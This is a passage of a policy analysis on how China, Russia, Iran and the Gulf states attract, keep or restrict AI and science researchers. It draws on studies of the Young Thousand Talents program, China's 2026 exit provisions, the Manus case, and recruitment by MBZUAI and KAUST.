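China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, proposes a "high-tech talent immigration system" to make the path from recruitment to settlement faster and more formal. Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan* also describes a "New Thousand Talents Program" that the city of Beijing would run to seek 1,000 top scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe, in AI and several other fields. Strider suggests that China may have made this a city program because the old national one drew so much attention. Strider sells companies intelligence about foreign threats, so it has a commercial reason to make such plans sound formidable.

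Strider also writes that China will need nearly six million skilled AI workers by 2030, and that no domestic training could close gaps of that size within five years. Recruiting 1,000 scientists could hardly close them either. Most of the six million would apply existing AI rather than invent new methods, and China will have to train nearly all of them itself. The case for recruiting the 1,000 is that they may have skills that few people in China have, or may be able to teach those skills to others.

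### Whom the young researchers' program attracted

The best-known evaluation of a Chinese talent program is *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful…?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023), published in *Science*. It examines how good the recruits were before they returned and how they did afterward. It first compares people who accepted offers between 2011 and 2013 with 73 who refused. (Axios gives the number who accepted as 339. *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a brief from SCCEI at Stanford, gives 399, which may be a misprint.) The averages below are for the years before anyone moved.

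| Before the offer | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Share with a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

More than half of the scientists who accepted offers had doctorates from the world's top 100 programs. As a group, they ranked in the top 15% of young, research-active scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, while those who refused ranked in the top 10%. The two groups differed much less in their papers than in their jobs. Most of those who refused already had their own laboratories, whereas most of those who accepted were working in someone else's and got their own through the offer.

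This result probably applies even more strongly to AI. A young AI researcher with a well-paid job at a frontier company has even less reason to accept a university grant than an assistant professor of chemistry does. The program would then mostly attract people who had not found such a job, though some of them may be excellent.

The comparison covers only part of the program. Ash and colleagues counted 1,132 people selected in those three years, 185 of whom did not take up their posts. They defined refusal more broadly than Shi and colleagues did, but Shi and colleagues could still have missed many people who turned the program down.

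### Whether the awards made them more productive

The difference between people who accept and people who refuse also makes it hard to measure what an award does. If the winners later publish more than those who refused, the award may have helped them, or they may have been about to do their best work anyway. Researchers therefore look for people who resembled the winners before the award but never received one. They compare how the two groups changed:

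estimated effect = change in the winners' output − change in the matched researchers' output

Suppose an award winner goes from three papers a year to five, while a matched researcher goes from three to four. The award's estimated effect is one paper a year, because the winner would probably have gained the other one without it.

Shi and colleagues matched each winner with people who stayed in universities abroad, had similar early records and had earned doctorates in the same field at the same university at about the same time. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, compared 1,563 winners with researchers who had moved to China without the award and with researchers who had never moved between countries. Ash and colleagues trained a statistical model on five years of publications and other career details to predict who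 would join the program, then paired each winner with the person whose predicted chance of joining was closest. The matched researchers all had Chinese surnames and experience abroad, but did not have to be living abroad.

| Study | Winners compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Similar people who stayed in universities abroad | 27% more papers |
| Huang and colleagues | Similar people who moved to China without the award | 0.9 more papers a year, 18% more citations |
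| Huang and colleagues | Similar people who never moved between countries | 2.1 more papers a year, 34% more citations |
| Ash and colleagues | Similar people with experience abroad but no award | No net change over six years |

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Ash and colleagues found that the winners' output fell for the first three years, while they moved and set up laboratories. In years four to six it was 13.5% higher than it would otherwise have been, which roughly made up for the early loss. Huang and colleagues also found that the benefit took several years to appear. A slow start is a greater drawback in AI than in chemistry, because what a recruit knows about training models may be out of date by the time the new laboratory is running well.

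The choice of comparison group also affects the results. Some of the researchers Ash and colleagues chose as matches may also have returned to China and received university funding, which would make the award look less valuable. Shi and colleagues compared winners only with people abroad, so their 27% combines the effect of the award with the effect of moving to China.

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence of the award's own effect by comparing winners with people who moved to China without it. Their comparison suggests that the extra money, status and doctoral students make a real difference to someone who is going to China anyway. But they found suitable matches for only about a third of the winners, because few people without the award had equally good records. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the strongest recruits.

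None of these methods fully solves the problem of selection. Two researchers with identical publication records may have different ideas for their next project, and the Chinese experts who interviewed candidates could ask about those ideas. If the experts chose well, the winners would have outperformed their matched peers even without the money. But people with poor prospects abroad were more likely to accept. If their matched peers had better prospects, the studies would underestimate the program's benefit to them.

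Shi and colleagues found convincing evidence that funding and team size explain much of the gain. Winners published 2.4 times as many papers as their peers as last author, usually the head of the laboratory. Adjusting for funding and team size reduced this to 1.4 times, so more than two-thirds of the gap was associated with having more money and people. The program is no less effective for this, since it offered the money and students. But the result suggests that an American university could have achieved much of the same gain by giving the same researchers their own laboratories.

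The benefit also depended on the field. Shi and colleagues found large gains in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, but none in mathematics or theoretical physics, where researchers need little equipment. Huang and colleagues found that computer science was among the fields that gained more, and that researchers who changed topic after moving tended to receive fewer citations. A ministry may therefore lose some of the benefit of recruiting a good scientist if it pushes them to switch to a national priority.

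### What returnees do for their colleagues

A recruit may also help scholars already in the department. Ash and colleagues estimated that each scholar in a department that received an award winner eventually published about 0.6 more papers. They compared these scholars with colleagues in other departments at the same university and with people in the same field elsewhere. They found no sign that the existing scholars received more grants, which suggests that those scholars learned from the newcomers rather than sharing their money.

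This is a surprisingly large effect for so few young researchers. The median department in the study had 188 scholars, so the gain would add up to more than 110 papers, while departments received almost five award winners each on average. Departments that were about to improve for other reasons may have been better at winning awards. The extra papers also appeared in respectable journals rather than the best ones.

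The recent study by Ru and colleagues covers scientists who returned to China with or without an award. According to SCCEI, they found that the most-cited half of Chinese scientists in the United States became about three percentage points more likely to return, relative to the other half, between 2003 and 2022. They also found that returning chemists did better than similarly qualified peers who had stayed, while returning life scientists did worse and physicists had mixed results.

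The finding for life scientists seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found that award winners in the life sciences outperformed their peers abroad. But Shi and colleagues counted papers, while Ru and colleagues looked at citations to work in a few elite journals. The award winners also received laboratories and staff that ordinary returnees may not have had. Both results could be correct if China helps life scientists publish more but is a less good environment for the most influential work.

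Ru and colleagues also linked one more returnee at a typical institution to a 17% improvement in the quality of work, judged by citations, among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreigner. They accounted for the institution's existing strength, but an institution that is improving quickly will both attract returnees and raise its own standards. The 15% gain among scientists who worked with a returnee, described in the previous section, is better evidence because the analysts could follow the same scientists before and after they did so.

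### Returning without an award

Most people who return to China do so without a national award. Kwan cites Education Ministry figures showing that 580,300 students came home in 2019 alone, while the young researchers' program brought in 3,083 scientists in seven years. The number of returning students rose from 14.6% of the number leaving in 2001 to 82.5% in 2019. Few of these students were researchers, but their decisions suggest that life and work in China had become much more attractive for reasons largely unrelated to talent programs.

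China has also spent heavily on research in general. Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov studied more than 300,000 articles in 40 leading journals for *The rise of China in academic research*. They credit the 2006 national science plan with a surge in which China overtook the United States as the largest producer of research. More money for laboratories attracts returnees and also helps scientists who never left. The young researchers' program used less than 0.5% of China's academic research budget, according to *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* in Physics World.

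Academics interviewed in *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding* (Teng, 2026) said that people the government had not targeted were now coming too. Lingling Zhang, who joined a Chinese business school after two decades in the United States, said she moved mainly for career reasons and valued her access to entrepreneurs. A foreign specialist in insect migration said he would not have come 15 years ago, but that the funding and support now available had changed his mind.

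Huang and colleagues found that the award's advantage was smaller for people who arrived in later years. They suggest that universities had begun offering similar packages to returnees who did not win it, although these later recruits had also had less time to benefit. If universities would make the same offers anyway, a national award increasingly pays for moves that would have happened without it.

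Companies probably attract AI researchers more than the state does. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have large research laboratories, and Strider reports that Chinese companies now send recruiters around the world, authorized to match or exceed local salaries. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are returning to China, and cites DeepSeek's rise as proof that they can succeed without working for an American company. A talent program may still matter to a returnee who wants to found a company or whose family needs a hukou.

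Strider also cites a LinkedIn survey in which 59% of overseas Chinese doctoral students planned to return after graduating, up from 38% a year earlier. LinkedIn users may not be typical, and plans often change when a good job offer arrives. But such a large rise in one year more likely reflects conditions in the United States and the Chinese job market than any change in the talent programs.

### Why few foreigners have come

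Young Thousand Talents was open to any nationality, but very few people without Chinese roots took part. MERICS's *Where China stands in the global race for talent* (2024) similarly found that, for high-quality talent in general, China was becoming more successful at attracting foreigners but had not done very well with people who had no existing link to the country.

The New York Times reported in October 2026 that the Chinese government had still not attracted AI scientists from overseas, although the country's booming AI industry had given local researchers good reason to stay. According to the article, which The Straits Times republished, China made recruiting the world's best scientists a national priority while the Trump administration made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. The article relies on the Carnegie study of NeurIPS authors. The shares published in that study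 imply that only about 3% of the leading researchers working in China took their first degree elsewhere.

That study is not yet a fair test of the K visa. The researchers it covers submitted their papers months before the visa existed, so few of them can have used it to move.

Money will not remove some of the obstacles. Futao Huang, a professor at Hiroshima University, told Teng that academics worry about their freedom and autonomy in China. A European scientist working in China said he could not work with institutes linked to the military because it was politically sensitive. Another said it took him time to get used to a system that depends more on personal relationships. Markku Larjavaara, a Finnish forestry expert, grew uncomfortable with China's closeness to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and has since left Peking University.

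China may do better with younger people from countries whose citizens have fewer good alternatives. Mejed Jebali, a Tunisian doctoral student in AI in Shanghai, told Teng that the scale and speed of Chinese research were "really amazing". Even if students like him stay, they will not appear among leading researchers for several years.

Famous recruits attract more attention than their numbers justify. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. Teng counted at least 20 prominent scientists who had moved to China in a year and noted that no official database exists. One of the 20, the German medical scientist Roland Eils, works at Fudan University only part time. A list of names can't show whether such moves have become more common or how much time each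 person spends in China.

Returnees can also face resentment in China. The Star's *US citizen, 'Chinese blood'* (2026) reports that after the biologist Yuan Junying won a major science prize, some people accused her of coming back only for the research funding, and she had to defend her American citizenship. Generous offers may make such resentment worse, because scientists who never left can reasonably ask why they receive less.

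### How the legal risk changed the programs

American prosecutions and the ban on federal grants for members of certain Chinese programs made part-time appointments much riskier for recruits than moving to China. This gave China a reason to prefer full-time recruits, who are more useful to it. However, the Young Thousand Talents program had required full-time work long before the China Initiative began.

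American universities could once check published lists to see whether a staff member had joined the young researchers' program, but Qiming's secrecy prevents such checks. Secrecy also suits projects that recruit people with sensitive knowledge, such as the former ASML engineers working on China's lithography machine.

### How much of the evidence is about AI

Almost all the evidence on these programs concerns science in general. More than half of the papers by Young Thousand Talents winners were in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and biochemistry. Ru and colleagues did not study computer science. Huang and colleagues included it, but the winners they followed had arrived by 2018, before companies spent heavily on large language models. The studies of NeurIPS and DeepSeek authors are about AI, but they trace where people studied and worked, not whether they won awards.

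Applying the older results to AI is also risky because Shi and colleagues compared winners with people who stayed in universities abroad. Many of the best AI researchers leave universities for companies, where they may publish little, so a similar study of AI would exclude some of the people China most wants to recruit.

The finding that awards help most in fields with expensive equipment may still be a useful guide. The most important equipment in AI is compute, and a talent grant buys very little of it by industry standards. The largest grant from the national overseas fund is 3 million yuan, or about $437,000. If one advanced chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the grant would pay for 10,000 chips for about 22 hours. That is enough for many small experiments but far too little to train a frontier model. A recruit who wants to train one needs a company or state laboratory with its own chips.

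## How states keep researchers from leaving

A government can keep its AI researchers by stopping them from leaving or by giving them good reasons to stay, and China does both. Jobs and universities kept most of its leading AI researchers at home before there were reports that officials were vetting trips by staff at private AI companies. Since 2025 the authorities have restricted travel by a growing but unknown number of people. These controls can keep the people they cover from leaving, but they also make returning to China riskier.

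### China's travel restrictions

Chinese state companies have long held their senior executives' passports, and the government has restricted travel by prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists. Private AI companies were mostly free of such limits until 2025. That year The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised, but not ordered, leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had been asked to hand in their passports.

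In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China now required leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before travelling abroad. Some engineers had previously had to report their travel plans but had not always needed approval. According to the report, officials were choosing people by their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer, and had told some founders, researchers and executives that the rule applied to them. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) carries the full text.

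On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, says in its summary that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of all restricted staff. Officials planned to add more people to the list over time.

All of this comes from unnamed sources. Ghosh (2026) wrote in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters could not immediately verify the May report. The Chinese government had not publicly confirmed the family rule by early October. Many other articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they add little independent evidence. Some also add details that Bloomberg did not include. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes researchers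 at several companies surrendering their passports, while the Bloomberg text mentions only approval for trips.

An executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company told Sing Tao (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper, that staff with access to classified information, including the executive, had faced travel restrictions for several years. Even a trip to Hong Kong needed strict approval. But the executive's family could travel, and the children could apply to study abroad. This separate account supports the claim that controls exist in private companies, and suggests that the family rule was far from universal.

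### Whom the 2026 provisions allow officials to stop

Premier Li Qiang signed China's new exit and entry provisions on 22 July 2026. They took effect on 15 September, nearly four months after Bloomberg's report about staff and 13 days before its report about families.

Press accounts differ on whether Chinese officials can stop someone from leaving merely for having valuable knowledge. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that they can stop engineers and founders whose expertise threatens industrial and technological security. MLex's *China links export-control violations to exit-ban risk* (2026) says there must first be a violation.

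The official text supports MLex. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese original with a translation. Under the third paragraph of Article 4, officials may stop a person who meets all of these conditions:

- The person is a Chinese citizen.
- The person has violated rules on export control, technology imports and exports, or similar matters.
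- The violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

The Commerce Ministry or another relevant central government department makes the decision. It has to show only that harm might occur, not that it has. The paragraph sets no time limit, whereas the bans for document fraud and for crimes abroad last six months to three years. It also doesn't mention AI, batteries or rare earths, which Prior describes as specific targets.

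Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not use this paragraph to stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. They also write that the provisions do not create a new general system of exit approval. If they are right, the provisions alone can't explain why an Alibaba researcher who has broken no rule needs permission for a holiday.

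The reported approvals might rest on an older law, the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012). It lets central government departments stop a citizen from leaving when national security or interests "may be compromised", even if the citizen has committed no violation. This broader power remains in force, and may be why some journalists and lawyers interpret the new provisions so broadly. But no official has said publicly which law, if any, the approvals rest on. An employer can also refuse to return a passport, which is different from a formal ban that border officers enforce.

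Article 6 requires the deciding department to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban. The department may withhold this notice if disclosure could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people might learn of a ban only at the airport. *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (Hamamoto, 2026) found no detailed rules for applying the new power, and no reported case of its use, as of 6 November.

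Article 4 applies to a returnee with an American green card, who is still a Chinese citizen, but not to one who has become an American citizen and enters China as a foreigner. Officials can still use other grounds, such as a criminal investigation or a pending civil case, to stop foreigners from leaving. The provisions might encourage Chinese researchers abroad to change citizenship before they go home.

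### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Two Chinese entrepreneurs started the company in Beijing, and it later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Prior attributes the move partly to American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and partly to a desire to reach global markets. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company for about $2 billion.

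Beijing could still restrict Manus after the company moved to Singapore. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two co-founders from leaving China while they reviewed its sale to Meta. In April China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, blocked the deal on national security grounds and required the companies to undo it. Meta had begun separating the two companies' operations and data systems by late September, according to Newtalk. Press accounts that month did not mention that the founders had been allowed to leave.

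The authorities stopped the founders from leaving almost six months before the new provisions took effect, so they must have used an older power or acted informally. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, thinks the provisions now provide a clear legal basis for such bans, but that is true only if the founders violated a relevant rule. Otherwise officials would still need the broader 2012 law.

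The travel ban gave Beijing power over people whose company was legally based outside China. Meta could keep the software in Singapore, but it could not easily run the business as planned while two Manus founders could not leave China. Undoing the deal is also harder than blocking it would have been. Engineers can separate databases, but Meta's staff will still know what they learned from Manus's staff during the months the companies worked together.

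Bloomberg's sources said the travel restrictions on AI staff were not necessarily connected to Manus, but the restrictions and the handling of the Manus case both serve the government's aim of preventing technology leaks. The case showed other founders that moving a company abroad may not be enough if its leaders still visit China on Chinese passports.

### Pay and company shares

Companies are mostly responsible for making China attractive to AI researchers. In early 2025 DeepSeek advertised research jobs with salaries of up to 110,000 yuan a month, paid for 14 months a year, for a total of 1.54 million yuan (about $210,000). That was high by Chinese standards but far below what American companies offered their most sought-after researchers.

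Shares can narrow the pay gap and give employees a reason to stay. Companies usually hand them over in stages, a process called *vesting*. Suppose a start-up promises a researcher shares worth $800,000, a quarter of them each year for four years. If the share price triples in the first year, a researcher who leaves at the end of that year gives up the remaining three-quarters, now worth $1.8 million. A rival has to offer at least that much to make the move worthwhile, and a company in California might decide that it costs too much.

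Giving employees shares helps keep them only if they expect to turn those shares into money. The Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave their staff a realistic chance to sell. The Manus case had the opposite effect, because it closed off one of the most common ways for a start-up's founders and employees to get paid. A founder who can't sell to an American buyer may see less reason to start a company in China.

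Unvested shares tie researchers to a company more than to a country. A ByteDance researcher who leaves loses them whether the new employer is Tencent or Google. Only the move to Google is a loss for the Chinese government, so companies that pay in shares spend some of that money preventing moves that don't matter to it.

### Training researchers at home

Efforts to keep researchers may work best before they go abroad. In 2019 China's Education Ministry approved the first 35 universities to offer undergraduate degrees in AI, and about five years later more than 500 offered them. In 2025 leading universities, including Tsinghua and Peking University, announced extra undergraduate places with an emphasis on AI and other strategic fields. Many of the new programs probably lack experienced teachers, so the number of universities is a better measure of the expansion's size than of its quality.

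Doctoral training matters more for frontier research. In 2021 analysts at Georgetown University forecast that China would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science and engineering by 2025, nearly twice as many as the United States. This gives students who want a good doctorate less need to leave. About three-fifths of leading researchers with Chinese first degrees now stay in China for further study.

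A state could keep many more researchers by training them at home. About 83% of Chinese citizens with American science doctorates stay in the United States, so of 100 students who go there for a doctorate, around 17 leave. If the same 100 studied in China and 90 of them stayed, China would have 90 researchers instead of at most 17, without recruiting anyone from abroad. The 90 is hypothetical, but even a much lower figure would be a large gain. These researchers would learn less about how American laboratories work, though.

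Research funding can also help states keep researchers. China spent more than 3.6 trillion yuan on research and development in 2024, about 8% more than in 2023. But a researcher who wants to train very large models may leave for the United States to get access to chips there.

### How an exit control changes the decision to return

Compulsion and attraction can work against each other. Zhao, the hypothetical doctoral student from the section on visa rules, has now graduated and has job offers in California and Beijing. She compares what each offer would be worth to her over five years. The figures are invented.

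| Value to Zhao over five years | Free to leave | Never allowed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in Beijing | $1,800,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Living near her family | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Freedom to leave later | $150,000 | $0 |
| **Total for Beijing** | **$2,100,000** | **$1,950,000** |
| **Total for California** | **$2,000,000** | **$2,000,000** |

The value of her freedom to leave comes from a simple calculation:

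chance she will want to leave × what she would gain by leaving × chance of permission

Zhao thinks there is a 30% chance that she will later want a job abroad, which would be worth $500,000 more to her than staying. If she is sure she would be allowed to go, the freedom to leave is worth 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000 to her, and she chooses Beijing. If she is sure she would be refused, she can't count on any of that value, and she chooses California. She would choose Beijing only if she thought the chance of permission was better than one in three.

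Her Beijing employer could solve the problem by paying her a little over $50,000 more. For a star researcher with the same 30% chance of wanting to go, if leaving would be worth $5 million, losing that freedom would cost $1.5 million. The control therefore most discourages the people China most wants back. A rule covering families would further discourage anyone who hopes to send a child to a foreign university.

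The control also gives people already in China a reason to leave earlier. An engineer who expected to work in Beijing until 35 and then move abroad might leave at 28, before becoming important enough to be put on the list. China would then lose seven years of that engineer's work.

Exit controls can stop some researchers from leaving but deter others from returning, so the net effect depends on how many people are in each group. Suppose a control stops 25 researchers a year from leaving, while 1,000 others abroad are considering a return. If the control deters 3% of them, the country loses 30 potential returnees to keep 25 researchers. The government might still prefer this if the 25 know the most valuable secrets. Restricting many people who have little sensitive knowledge would be harder to justify.

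### Whether the controls deter anyone

So far the evidence of deterrence consists of reasonable predictions, not counts of people who stayed away or left early. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying home and leaving earlier in their careers. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than China's tighter controls on money, partly because people may refuse foreign postings for fear of an indefinite ban. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks the combined measures could further weaken confidence in the economy.

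The available data on researchers are too old to settle the question. China's retention rate rose between 2022 and 2025, mostly before the reported approvals, so attraction probably caused the rise. China therefore introduced its strictest known controls on private AI staff when it was already keeping more of its researchers than before.

A better test would compare people who face different risks. If exit controls deter returnees, returns should fall more among Chinese citizens in AI and chips than among people who work in fields without controls or hold foreign passports. If the controls prompt engineers to leave early, the average age of those leaving China should fall. These changes would take several years to appear in publication records, and many of the people concerned work at companies and publish little.

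### Russia after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, an industry association told the Russian parliament that between 50,000 and 70,000 IT workers had left the country by late March. In December the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, put the number abroad at about 100,000, or a tenth of IT companies' workforce. He said that about 80% of those abroad were still working for Russian employers.

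The Russian government responded within days of the invasion of Ukraine, mainly with incentives. It exempted accredited IT companies from profit tax for three years and offered their employees cheap mortgages at no more than 5% interest. Young men with suitable degrees and jobs at these companies could defer military service. When Russia mobilised reservists in September, it exempted many IT specialists.

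Unlike a high salary, the draft deferment protected workers from a danger the state had created, and they could lose it by moving to an employer that did not qualify. The mortgage also depended on staying in the industry. Both benefits gave people a reason to stay in Russia, but the deferment was worth most to those who most feared the draft, and they could escape the draft entirely by leaving the country.

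The researcher Johannes Wachs used GitHub profiles to track software developers leaving Russia. Of the active developers who listed a location in Russia in early 2021, 11.1% listed another country by November 2022, compared with 2.8% of developers from similar countries in the region. Another 13.2% had hidden their location, compared with 2.4% in the comparison countries. The developers who left were more active and had more connections to other programmers than those who stayed.

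The incentives did not prevent a large loss, but they may have reduced it. Nobody can know how many people would have left without them, and the mobilisation in September gave people a new reason to go. Employment in Russia's IT industry later grew again, according to official figures, but new graduates can restore the number of workers much faster than they can replace the experience of the best workers.

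Some Russian politicians wanted harsher measures, including limits on remote work from abroad. The digital ministry opposed a general ban because it could push people to cut ties with Russian employers. By Shadayev's figures, a ban would have put about 80,000 people's work at risk. Russia faced a choice similar to China's, but these workers had already left, and Russia had much less to offer them at home.

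### Iran

Iran has lost skilled people for much longer. Stanford University researchers estimated that the number of Iranian-born people living abroad rose from about half a million before the 1979 revolution to 3.1 million in 2019. Most are not scientists, but American surveys suggest that around nine in ten Iranians who earn science doctorates in the United States are still there five years later.

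Iran also combines restrictions with incentives. Men generally have to complete military service before they can travel freely, and those who want to study abroad before serving may have to leave a large deposit with the state. The National Elites Foundation, a government body, offers selected graduates research grants and lets some of them do a research project instead of ordinary military service. There is little good evidence on how many people these benefits have kept in the country.

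American restrictions on Iranians entering the country have probably also discouraged those already there from going home, which deepens the shortage of people that Iran's own programs are trying to fix. Iranian students have often received single-entry visas, so those who visited home risked being unable to return and finish their degrees. The current entry ban increases that risk.

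## How the Gulf states and Europe recruit foreign researchers

Few leading AI researchers grew up in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia, so neither country can staff an AI industry mainly with its own graduates, as China did, and both have to hire foreigners. European countries train many good researchers but keep only about 60% of the leading ones. Since 2025, European governments have offered new grants to attract scientists from abroad, especially from the United States.

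The Gulf states can offer untaxed pay and plenty of compute, but foreign staff may leave in the kind of crisis these states want to be ready for. Europe's grants cover every science, and the results published so far total a few hundred researchers. It is not known how many of them work on AI.

### What the Gulf states offer

Foreign workers in the Gulf have traditionally needed an employer to sponsor them in order to stay. The UAE's golden visa removes this requirement for scientists and some other professionals for up to ten years, and Saudi Arabia offers people with special talents a five-year residency. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) describes two more visas that the UAE introduced in 2022, one that gives people up to 120 days to look for a job and one that lets skilled workers sponsor themselves. In the United States, Zhao, the hypothetical student from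 the section on visa rules, would normally need an employer to petition for her.

Neither country taxes salaries. If a researcher in California earns $400,000 and pays 38% of it in tax, an employer in Abu Dhabi can match their take-home pay with a salary of $248,000. The advantage is smaller for American citizens, because the United States taxes their income above an allowance even when they live abroad. Ray and colleagues write that Emirati salaries compete with Silicon Valley's. Google, which runs training programs with the Emirati government, supported their report. Their claim is plausible for most AI engineers, but the few researchers whom frontier companies most want can earn far more in California.

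The UAE founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi in 2019. All its students receive full scholarships, and its professors do not have to seek research grants, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*. Semafor's *Life returning to normal at Abu Dhabi AI university, president says* (2026) reports that, in return, the government owns the intellectual property that researchers develop on campus.

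King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, has an unusual amount of compute for a university. Its Shaheen III supercomputer has 2,800 of Nvidia's GH200 chips and ranked 18th in the world in November 2025, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer*. At $2 per chip-hour, renting that many chips for a year would cost about $49 million, over 100 times the largest grant from China's overseas fund for young scientists. But KAUST's AI researchers have to share the machine with the university's other scientists.

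Researchers who want to build large models can join a state-backed developer. Abu Dhabi has G42, a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government laboratory. *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (Zalayat, 2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, describes Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN as a national AI company directly under the crown prince. The Saudi government wants HUMAIN to control every stage of the AI business, as Aramco does in oil.

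### Who has come and what they have built

The UAE ranked second in the world for net migration of AI workers in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index (Jassem, 2026, *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers*). It had a net gain of 4.4 people with AI skills for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in the country. But another Stanford measure ranks it 22nd out of 24 countries for concentration of AI talent (Ray and colleagues). The two rankings probably differ because many AI workers are arriving in a country that started with very few. Most of the newcomers probably apply AI rather than do research on it.

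By August 2026, MBZUAI had more than 900 students and 140 faculty, according to MBZUAI (2026). Another MBZUAI (2026) announcement names the 24 faculty who had joined since January, only 13 of whom hold residential posts. The other 11 are affiliated, adjunct or visiting, and most of them have a main job elsewhere. Anil Jain, for example, a pioneer of fingerprint and face recognition, remains a professor at Michigan State University. China had the same difficulty with its Thousand Talents Plan, whose senior recruits often gave Chinese universities only part of their time.

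Of the 13 residential recruits, six had been working in the United States and two in Hong Kong or mainland China. Most of the others had worked in Europe or Russia, and one was MBZUAI's own first doctoral graduate. Four are computational biologists and one is a professor of journalism. Only one works mainly on large language models, and none came straight from a company that trains frontier models. The university is hiring good academics, but they are unlikely to know much about how OpenAI or Google trains a large model. G42 or TII may have hired people with that knowledge.

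MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, told Semafor that 80% of its graduates had chosen to stay in the UAE, or about 560 people if that applies to all of its more than 700 alumni. That share is high for a university whose students come from dozens of countries, but the figure is Xing's own, and most alumni graduated too recently to tell whether they will settle. Better evidence is that more than 40 of the new doctoral students in 2026 already had a master's degree from MBZUAI.

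Gulf institutions have produced several models. TII's Falcon models were among the strongest open-weight models when they appeared in 2023. G42 developed Jais, a model for Arabic and English, and HUMAIN offers an Arabic model called ALLaM. But outside researchers who spoke anonymously for DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) found Jais's results "surprisingly poor", and others thought MBZUAI had overstated the performance of K2 Think, its reasoning model of September 2025.

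K2 Think was also adapted from an open-weight Alibaba model, so it was weak evidence that MBZUAI could train a large model without outside help. MBZUAI has since trained a 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2, from scratch, which is an advance in latent capability, though K2-V2 is still well short of a frontier model. Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, told DW that the region remained "a consumer rather than a primary producer" of AI and relied on expatriate expertise.

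### American chips and Chinese staff

More than half of the world's leading AI researchers earned their first degree in China. Chinese researchers are therefore an obvious source of recruits for the Gulf, but also the most likely to worry American officials. In 2023 Chinese citizens made up 20% of KAUST's students, 34% of its postdoctoral researchers and 9% of its faculty, according to LCRS Politica's *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*. KAUST was then waiting for the chips for its Shaheen III supercomputer, and staff warned the university's leaders that Chinese ties could put the supercomputer at risk.

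Soon after his appointment in 2024, KAUST's president, Edward Byrne, indicated that the university would cut its ties with China if they endangered its access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *KAUST Unveils ‘Shaheen III,’ the Most Powerful Supercomputer in Middle East* reports that KAUST took ownership of the chips in October 2025 under the conditions of a US export licence. KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* now requires everyone from professors to students to go through an approval process, based on US rules, to get a high-performance chip.

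KAUST would have lost a third of its postdoctoral researchers under a ban on Chinese staff. The figures are from 2023, before the licence, so the Chinese share may have fallen since.

In the UAE, the pressure was mainly on G42, which cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023 and removed equipment made by Huawei. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) describes a September 2024 US licence for chips at a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE. The licence required Microsoft to deny access to anyone who was physically in China, worked for the Chinese government or worked for any organisation headquartered in China. It also prohibited anyone from using the facility to train models for people from countries under a US arms embargo.

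G42 bars Chinese nationals from working in its data centres and screens all workers, customers and visitors there, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

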